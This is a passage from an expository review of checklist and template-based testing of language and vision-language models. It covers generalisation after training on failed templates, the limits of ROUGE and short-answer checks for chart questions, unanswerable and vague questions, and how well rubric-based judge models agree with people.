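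The builder also needs to read some of the failures. Suppose a model fails 180 of 400 cases, or 45%, and the builder reads 50 of those failures, chosen at random, and finds 19 false alarms. The estimate of real failures is then about 112, or 28% of the cases, with a plausible range of 22% to 34%. A larger sample narrows the range. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) analyses 192 of 7,899 reported failures. A purely random sample of that size would give the share of false alarms to within about seven percentage points. Reading some of the passes as well can reveal answers that passed by luck or because the matching rule was too loose.

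A team that can't read many failures after every update can still watch for changes in the failure rate, as Terragni (2026) recommends in *From Untestable to Testable*. This works only while the share of false alarms stays about the same. If a new version starts answering in full sentences and the scoring accepts only one-word answers, the failure rate will rise even if the model reads images as well as before.

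## Does training on failed templates give the model the missing ability?

Once a tester has removed the false alarms, the remaining failures are worth fixing. The program that wrote the failed cases can write thousands more for training. Luz de Araujo and Roth describe a dilemma for developers. Ignoring the failures wastes what the checklist found, but training on similar cases may teach the model the templates rather than the ability they are meant to test.

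### Why new cases from the same template can't settle it

Suppose a sentiment model fails on "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". A developer trains it on 1,000 sentences from that template and tests it on 1,000 others with different nouns and adjectives. The model will pass if it has learned how negation works, but it will also pass if it has only learned to reverse the adjective's sentiment when a sentence ends in "but it wasn't". In the second case, it may still fail on "The plane was hardly awful". The score is the same in both cases because the test sentences follow the same pattern as the training sentences.

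For this reason, *Checking HateCheck* (2022), an earlier paper by Luz de Araujo and Roth, treats success on new cases of a trained behaviour as only a sanity check.

Training on a template's questions can raise a vision-language model's score without improving its ability to see. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates but from other scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points, to 57.1. When they withheld the videos, its score still rose by 18.8 points, to 44.7. Most of the improvement could have come from learning which answers the templates tend to have.

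### Leaving behaviours out of training

In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth trained BERT on CheckList's tests for sentiment analysis, duplicate questions and reading comprehension, keeping some cases of every behaviour for testing. They also left each behaviour out of training in turn and tested the model on it. They did the same with whole capabilities, such as negation, and with whole test types, such as the invariance tests.

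The paper's main results use the same combined score *G* as the GPT-3.5 results. Rearranging its formula gives the average pass rate *p* from *G* and the benchmark score *a*:

*p* = *aG*/(2*a* − *G*)

The table shows the resulting pass rates in per cent. In every row except the first, the model was trained on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and checklist cases.

| Tested on | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Reading comprehension |
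|---|---|---|---|
| All behaviours, no checklist training | 61 | 63 | 56 |
| Behaviours included in training | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Behaviours left out | 89 | 70 | 58 |
| Capabilities left out | 72 | 65 | 51 |
| Test types left out | 60 | 64 | 51 |

The method worked almost perfectly on all three tasks when tested on behaviours included in training. On behaviours left out of training, the sentiment model kept most of its improvement, but the reading model gained about two points instead of 41. When a whole capability was left out, the reading model did worse than it had with no checklist training.

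Luz de Araujo and Roth tried eight training methods, including several designed to discourage shortcuts, each with three mixes of data. In sentiment analysis, 20 of the 24 combinations significantly improved the combined score for unseen capabilities. Seven did so in detecting duplicate questions, and none did in reading comprehension.

Training on one behaviour can also make a model worse at a similar one. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" mean the same thing, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" do not. The templates are nearly identical, so a model trained on only one of them can learn that questions with swapped names are always duplicates, or never are, and get every case of the other template wrong. In such cases the model does better if neither template is in its training data.

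Luz de Araujo and Roth also found that CheckList's released data wrongly labelled the second kind of pair as duplicates. This may explain why RoBERTa had a 100% failure rate on both word-order tests in 2020. If the published failure rates were calculated with the same labels, a model that treated every swap as a change of meaning would have failed every case of both.

### The cost to ordinary accuracy

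The mix of training data greatly affected the models' scores on the original benchmarks. The table gives these scores in per cent for fine-tuning without any of the special methods. For reading comprehension, the score is the share of answers that exactly match the reference.

| Training data | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 91.7 | 91.3 | 84.6 |
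| Ordinary data, then checklist cases only | 82.3 | 89.4 | 3.8 |
| Both together from the start | 91.3 | 91.9 | 85.5 |
| Ordinary data, then both together | 90.8 | 91.8 | 83.4 |

The reading model in the second row could hardly answer an ordinary question, yet it passed roughly 90% of the checklist cases it was tested on. Some models trained this way passed the invariance tests by always answering them with the first word of the text, a full stop or nothing. They gave the same useless answers to ordinary questions but answered the minimum functionality tests almost perfectly.

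Something similar happened when a sentiment model's second round of training used only invariance and directional tests. The model then classified 95% of film-review sentences as negative, although only about 47% were negative. It classified almost none of the sentences in the minimum functionality tests as negative.

Averaged over the eight methods and three tasks, the benchmark score was 67.5% after a second round of training on checklist cases alone, 76.3% after training on ordinary and checklist data together from the start, and 88.0% after training on ordinary data first and then on both. Without checklist training, it was 89.2%. The 76.3% average makes mixing from the start look worse than it was, because a few of the special methods did very badly with it. Three of them treated the ordinary data as one group among as many as 54, so the model probably saw too little of it. With plain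 fine-tuning, both ways of mixing the data prevented most of the drop in score. Training on ordinary data first made the score depend less on the method.

Luz de Araujo and Roth nonetheless advised against training on behavioural tests with the methods available in 2023. All their results are for BERT, and a larger model might generalise better to unseen behaviours.

### Using templates to train vision-language models

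A more recent approach uses templates to produce varied training data instead of repairing particular failures. Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, trained Qwen3-VL models on images without any human-written questions or answers. The method has five steps:

1. The model converts each image into a structured record, such as a scene graph for a photograph or a table for a chart.
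2. Programs from 70 template families read the record, write questions and compute the answer keys. One chart family asks whether the sum of the two highest values is greater than the sum of the three lowest.
3. The model rewords each question, and the key stays the same.
4. The model checks each fact behind the key against the image. The system also discards questions that the model can usually answer without the image, and those it gets right every time or never in eight attempts.
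5. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for giving the computed answer.

The records can be wrong because the model makes them itself. One record listed a chart's three highest values as 4.8 each, for a sum of 14.4, but the chart showed values above 5 for recent years. The fact check caught the error. To make the records more accurate, Heakl and colleagues had the model produce four records for each image and trained it on the one with the largest share of confirmed facts, if that record was clearly better than average. Human raters judged 94.4% of the final answer keys correct, compared with 76.4% when the label was the model's most common answer.

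The table shows the change in percentage points on four of the ten benchmarks, and the average over all ten.

| Benchmark | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | +7.9 | +9.6 | +7.4 |
| ScienceQA | +7.4 | +5.6 | +3.8 |
| GQA | +1.3 | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| SEED-Bench | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Average of ten | +3.2 | +2.3 | +2.4 |

All ten scores rose at every size, and the averages for three models from other families rose by 1.5 to 1.8 points. Memorising the templates can't easily explain this, because the benchmarks were not made from them. GQA is the most similar to the training data, since programs also generated its questions from scene graphs. If the models had only become better at template-like questions, scores on GQA should have risen more than scores on MMMU, but they rose much less.

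Practice with the answer format is not enough to explain the gains either. The smallest model's average fell from 59.2% to 58.0% when it trained on questions from the original, less accurate records, where about 13% of the answer keys were wrong. It is less clear that the models got better at seeing. Models can answer about half of MMMU's questions without the images, so some of the gain on MMMU could come from better reasoning about text.

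Training on more template families seems to help. The smallest model gained an average of 1.9 points with ten families and 3.2 with all 70. The largest improvement for a single family was 7.4 points, on questions about differences between chart values, while questions about whether an object was present did not improve. These gains came from training on a broad set of questions that the model could already answer some of the time. A template with a 98.9% failure rate would supply few such questions. If every attempt had the same 1.1% chance of success, the model would answer only about 8% of the template's questions correctly at least once in eight attempts, and the system would discard the other questions.

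Training on a narrow task can carry over very little to similar ones. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to estimate how far to move the top block of a tower sideways to make the tower stable. The model scored almost exactly 20 out of 20 on new pictures. When the block started on the floor beside the tower, it scored slightly below zero, although it still had to give only a sideways distance. The results were much the same whether the model learned by trial and error or from correct examples.

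A low score on a related task can also come from answers in the wrong format. One model learned by trial and error to give a sideways and an upward distance. When asked for the sideways distance alone, it scored 5.4, partly because it kept giving two numbers. Among answers in the right format, it scored 12.8.

### Why did the benchmarks barely move?

Gupta and colleagues gave MatCha extra training that removed most of its checklist failures on colour, but its score on the ChartQA benchmark barely changed. Retraining by Jimenez and colleagues likewise removed most of LXMERT's failures on negation but barely changed its score on GQA. State Realization Tuning, from *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, also produced large gains, but the same procedure built its training and test questions.

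One explanation is that the benchmarks rarely test the repaired ability. If one question in 200 depended on negation, a 60-point improvement on those questions would raise the overall score by only 0.3 points. GQA's unchanged score is therefore weak evidence of whether LXMERT learned to handle negation.

The other explanation is that the models learned only the templates, as BERT largely did in reading comprehension. Both explanations could be partly true. Rarity is probably not the whole explanation for MatCha, because its ChartQA score rose much less than it would have if the training had fully carried over. MatCha gained more on PlotQA, which uses different charts, and this suggests that some of the training carried over. But PlotQA's questions also come from templates, so the gain is consistent with either explanation.

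To tell the two explanations apart, a tester needs questions that require the same ability but are worded differently from the template. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model trained on questions such as "Are there no apples in this picture?"

| Test | If the model learned negation | If it learned only the template |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording, new pictures and objects | Improves | Improves |
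| Negated questions that people wrote themselves | Improves | Barely changes |
| "Are there no fewer than two apples in this picture?" | Usually right | Often wrong, because it reverses the answer |
| Same wording, no picture | Falls to guessing | May stay above guessing |

The comparison also needs a control model trained for just as long on templates for an unrelated ability. Any improvement the two models share probably comes from practice with the answer format or from extra training in general.

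Much of the material for testing MatCha already exists. If 7.5% of ChartQA's 2,500 test questions concern colour, shape or location, a researcher could compare the original and retrained models on just those roughly 190 questions. That is enough to detect an improvement of about ten points, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores. Heakl and colleagues' method has 70 template families, so it also suits the kind of test that Luz de Araujo and Roth used. A researcher could leave out every family that involves chart arithmetic, train on the rest, and see whether the model still improves on sums and differences.

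## What does a checklist of short extractive answers leave untested?

Checklists favour short answers because a program can compute the correct answers and mark the replies. They therefore don't test summaries, explanations or judgements about which findings matter. Gupta and colleagues' published examples also each have one clear meaning and an answer in the chart, so they don't test whether a model can say that information is missing or ask what the user meant.

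Open questions about charts ask for different kinds of answers. Kantharaj and colleagues sorted 100 questions from OpenCQA, their dataset of such questions, and found that 37% asked for a description of one item or group, 37% for a summary of a pattern, 20% for a comparison and 6% for the main findings of the whole chart.

### Wrong answers with the right numbers

Suppose a line chart shows the percentage of commuters who cycle to work in two towns. The data are invented.

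| Town | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easton | 10 | 14 | 18 | 23 | 28 |
| Weston | 20 | 21 | 35 | 24 | 22 |

An example of a short-answer question is "What percentage of Easton's commuters cycled in 2022?", and the correct answer is 23. An example of an open question is "How has cycling to work changed in the two towns?" A good answer would be that Easton's share rose steadily and overtook Weston's by 2024, while Weston's jumped in 2020 and then fell back almost to where it started. None of the answers below is a good one, even though every number in them is correct.

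| Answer | Problem |
|---|---|
| Weston's share stayed level, at 20% in 2016 and 22% in 2024. | It misses the jump to 35% and the fall afterwards. |
| Easton's share rose slightly, from 10% to 28%. | The share almost tripled. |
| Weston, at 35%, is ahead of Easton, at 28%. | It compares 2020 with 2024. |
| Weston reached 35% in 2020 because it built cycle lanes. | The chart doesn't give a cause. |
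| In 2024, the shares were 28% and 22%. | It doesn't describe any change. |
| A list of all ten values | The reader still has to find the pattern. |

Mistakes like these can be more common than misread values. In the model-written captions analysed in *VisText* (2023), 3.2% of statements gave a wrong value, 8.5% gave the wrong direction for a trend, and 22.9% attached a trend to the wrong item or period. The last figure may include misread values, because *VisText* put ambiguous cases in that group. *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?* (2023) has a separate category for errors of degree, such as calling a gradual increase sharp. In *MatplotAlt* (2025), GPT-4's invented statements mostly fitted the rest of the description, and some gave a made-up explanation for a trend.

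Newer models still have trouble choosing and explaining what matters. In *ChartFI*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026) had seven models describe 896 complex charts, mostly from computer science papers. About 95% of GPT-5.4's statements were correct, but a judge model gave its descriptions only 3.3 out of 5 for prioritising the important findings and 2.4 for explaining their causes. The models often emphasised whatever stood out visually, such as the darkest cells of a heatmap, regardless of whether it was important.

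### The OpenCQA result

Gupta and colleagues tested their models on OpenCQA before and after extra training guided by their checklist. They scored the answers with ROUGE, a family of metrics that measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatCha | 29.19 | 29.6 | +0.41 |
| DePlot with Flan-UL2 | 36.52 | 35.47 | −1.05 |

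They considered a small gain unsurprising because they had designed the checklist, and therefore the training, for extractive questions. They did not discuss DePlot's lower score.

The 1.7-point average improvement in the paper's abstract combines MatCha's three accuracy gains on ChartQA and PlotQA with its change in word overlap on OpenCQA. That average has no clear meaning, because a change in word overlap doesn't correspond to any number of correct answers. The three accuracy gains alone average 2.2 points. For DePlot, all four changes average 0.9 points.

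### Why is ROUGE a weak measure?

The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts matching words. If an answer has *a* words, the reference has *r* words and *m* of them match, the usual score is

ROUGE-1 = 2*m*/(*a* + *r*)

ROUGE-L uses the same formula, but *m* is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference answer is "Easton overtook Weston by 2024".

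| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weston overtook Easton by 2024 | No | 100% | 60% |
| Easton moved from second place to first | Yes | 17% | 17% |

ROUGE also gives low scores to correct answers that are much longer than the reference. In an example from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the reference answer to a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written is "1813". A 12-word sentence that names Jane Austen and gives the right year scores only 15% on ROUGE-1. Low scores for long but correct answers were the most frequent kind of ROUGE error in that analysis. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) found that ROUGE-L agreed well with people's ratings on factual questions with closed answers, but poorly on open-ended ones.

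The same problem appears with charts. In *ChartFI*, about 5% of GPT-5.4's statements were wrong, compared with 27% of Llama 4 Scout's, but their ROUGE scores were only about three points apart (22.1 and 19.2). If models with such different error rates can score this closely, MatCha's gain of 0.4 ROUGE points and DePlot's loss of about one are weak evidence that their answers became more or less accurate.

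The version of ROUGE also makes a large difference to the score, and Gupta and colleagues don't specify which they used. One of Kantharaj and colleagues' models scored 42.9 on ROUGE-1 and 33.3 on ROUGE-L for the same answers. Human annotators rated 92% of that model's answers highly for fluency, but only 45% highly for factual correctness. Kantharaj and colleagues called for better automatic measures.

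### Questions the chart can't answer

A model that always tries to answer can do well on a checklist if every question has an answer. *ChartHal* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) has 1,062 questions, including some about information missing from the chart and some with a false premise, such as "Since Easton's share fell after 2018, what was it in 2022?" The table shows the percentage of acceptable answers, as judged by GPT-4o.

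| Model | Answerable | Missing information | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 79.9 | 16.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5 | 67.8 | 30.8 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.6 | 52.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.6 | 69.8 | 19.0 |

GPT-5 mini did best on the answerable questions and worst of these four on the others. These are 2025 models, so newer ones may do better, but the results show that accuracy on answerable questions can be a poor guide to whether a model notices missing information. The false-premise scores are harder to interpret because a model had to point out the contradiction to pass. Replying "23%" to the example about Easton would fail even though the value is right.

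The prompt can change these results drastically. On unanswerable questions from another chart benchmark, CharXiv, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 76.0% when the prompt included instructions for responding to such questions and 1.4% when it didn't. The higher score doesn't prove that the model could distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones, because a model that refused every question would score 100%.

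Testers can prevent this by pairing questions. *Dr. No* (2026) describes MM-UPD, a multiple-choice test in which each solvable question has an unsolvable version. The unsolvable version may leave out the correct option, offer options that don't fit the question, or ask something that doesn't fit the image. The strictest score requires a model to answer the solvable version correctly and decline to answer the unsolvable one.

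A templated checklist could do the same for charts. A program can fill "What is the value for {country}?" once with a country in the chart and once with a country that isn't, so the right response to each question is known in advance. Recognising a refusal in free text is harder, because models can word it in many ways. Offering "not shown" as an option solves that, but it is also a clue that the information might be missing.

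### Questions that are too vague

Template questions are usually explicit, while people often rely on the picture to fill in the details. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 questions with images from Korean online communities, such as "How do I remove this?" with a photograph of a ceiling fitting. They rewrote each question to make it explicit. GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and GPT-5 Nano's from 21.2% to 43.0%. In a smaller English test, the gains were 3 to 7 points.

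Part of this improvement probably came from help with recognizing what was in the image, because the rewritten questions also described it. One named the video game in a screenshot. The scoring counted only the content of an answer, so a model that replied "Which part do you want to remove?" would have scored nothing, even if that was the most useful response. Choi and colleagues point to ClearVQA, a separate benchmark that tests whether models can ask such questions about images.

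### Splitting an open answer into criteria

The main alternative to word overlap is to list what a good answer should contain and have a judge model check each item. For the cycling chart, the judge could check whether the answer describes Easton's steady rise, Weston's jump and fall, and the change in which town leads. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) recommends that each criterion assert one fact and concern something observable in the answer, not the impression it makes.

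A list of separate facts can't express every requirement of a good answer. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) wrote criteria for 1,813 questions about photographs, most taken with smart glasses. One question asks what a dish is, what its main ingredients are and how to prepare it. Some criteria check that steps are in the right order, and others accept any two items from a longer list when no particular example is essential. By the researchers' count, 98% of the questions needed more than isolated facts.

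A program converts this structure into about 15 separate checks per question, grouped by importance. A judge model marks each one as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. If *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of checks with these four results, the score for a group is

score = (*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*)

An answer that meets six checks, partly meets one and omits three scores 6.5/10, or 65%. If it contradicts one of those three instead of omitting it, the score falls to 4.5/11, or 41%. The final score gives the most important group 60% of the weight.

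Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 58.7%. It missed 29% of the checks and contradicted only 4%, so its main weakness was incomplete answers. A short-answer checklist can't reveal this weakness because there is nothing to leave out of a one-word answer.

But a list of expected content can miss false additions. An answer about the cycling chart could meet all the criteria and also claim that cycle lanes caused Weston's jump, because that claim doesn't contradict any of them. To catch it, a judge has to compare the whole answer with the chart, as in *ChartFI*. Wang, Shao and colleagues also tried splitting descriptions into single facts before checking them, but this could shorten "significantly increase" to "increases" and hide an error of degree.

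### Do judge models agree with people?

Three 2026 studies compared judge models with people on individual criteria. *BLUEX v2* (2026) used answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, *FinResearchBench II* (2026) used financial reports, and *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used models' reasoning. They report simple agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

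kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each mark 80% of criteria as met, they will agree 68% of the time by chance. An observed agreement of 89% then gives a kappa of 0.66.

| Study | Items checked | Judge and human agree | Kappa | Two humans agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BLUEX v2* | 200 | 87.0–89.5% | 0.64–0.69 | 94.5% | 0.82 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | 4,052 | 84.8% | 0.69 | 81.1% | 0.62 |
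| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards* | 664 | 89.3% | 0.76 | not reported | not reported |

Judges are therefore useful, but a noticeable number of their decisions are disputed. If each answer had 15 checks, and a judge and a person had an independent 11% chance of disagreeing on each, they would agree on every check for only about 17% of answers. Averaging partly cancels out disagreements in opposite directions but doesn't remove a consistent bias. In *BLUEX v2*, the judge's most common error was accepting something that people had rejected.

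Judges can also differ in the scores they give. In Chen and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave scores within two points of each other and ranked all 14 models identically. Qwen3-VL 235B scored every model 4 to 11 points higher than Gemini did but ranked them similarly. The rankings are therefore more dependable than the scores.

Agreement among judge models doesn't prove that people would agree with them. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the criteria made judge models agree more with one another but not with people. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with one another on a verifiable criterion, but only 58% and 66% as much on two subjective ones. This suggests that a judge should be better at checking whether an answer mentions Weston's peak than whether it identifies the most important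 finding.

The wording and quality of the criteria also matter. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* that examples and extra context tended to raise agreement between automated raters and people, while more complex criteria tended to lower it. In *RubricBench* (2026), a judge choosing the better of two answers was right 83% of the time with human-written criteria and 54% of the time with model-written criteria. Guessing would give 50%.

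Even a small change to the marking scheme requires a new human check. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), kappa, a measure of agreement, fell from 0.89 to 0.45 after the researcher added a category for answers that include an extra claim. Each check covered only 30 parts of answers, and five of the 12 disagreements in the second were the researcher's own mistakes. Agreement can also depend on the model being tested. In *ChartNet*, GPT-4o graded tables that models had extracted from charts, and its scores correlated with a person's at 0.86 for a strong model and 0.62 for a weak one.

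A computed key avoids most of these problems. It takes almost no effort to apply and always gives the same answer the same verdict, whereas changing the judge can make scoring more lenient. It also lets a tester add thousands of cases without writing new criteria. For charts, a tester could keep part of this advantage by computing the criteria from the data table. A program can work out that Easton's share rose in every period and that Weston's peaked in 2020, so the judge only has to decide whether the answer includes those facts.

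### Does a model have to pass the short questions first?

Defenders of short-answer checklists can argue that a model that can't read a value can't summarise it, so passing is necessary for summarising even if it isn't sufficient. Wang, Shao and colleagues provide some support for this, having found that misreading a bar's height or a line's position could lead a model to describe the wrong trend or name the wrong maximum.

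The argument overstates the need to read exact values, though. The good answer about Easton and Weston contains no percentages, and a model could give it by looking at the shapes of the lines. MatCha usually found the largest value even though it was poor at reading values. A model needs to read exact values only when its answer quotes them or calculates with them. Matching each line to the right town is more fundamental, because a model that confuses the towns will get almost everything else wrong.

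There is better evidence that passing such a checklist isn't enough. Chen and colleagues rewrote their questions to name the object in the photograph, so that models no longer had to recognise it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose by 15 points to 73.7%, and the other models gained between 7 and 22 points. Recognition was an obstacle, but even with the object named, the best model's answers were incomplete.

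A tester could measure this gap for charts by asking a model to read every value and describe the trend in each chart. The tester would then calculate how often the model gets the description wrong after reading all the values correctly.
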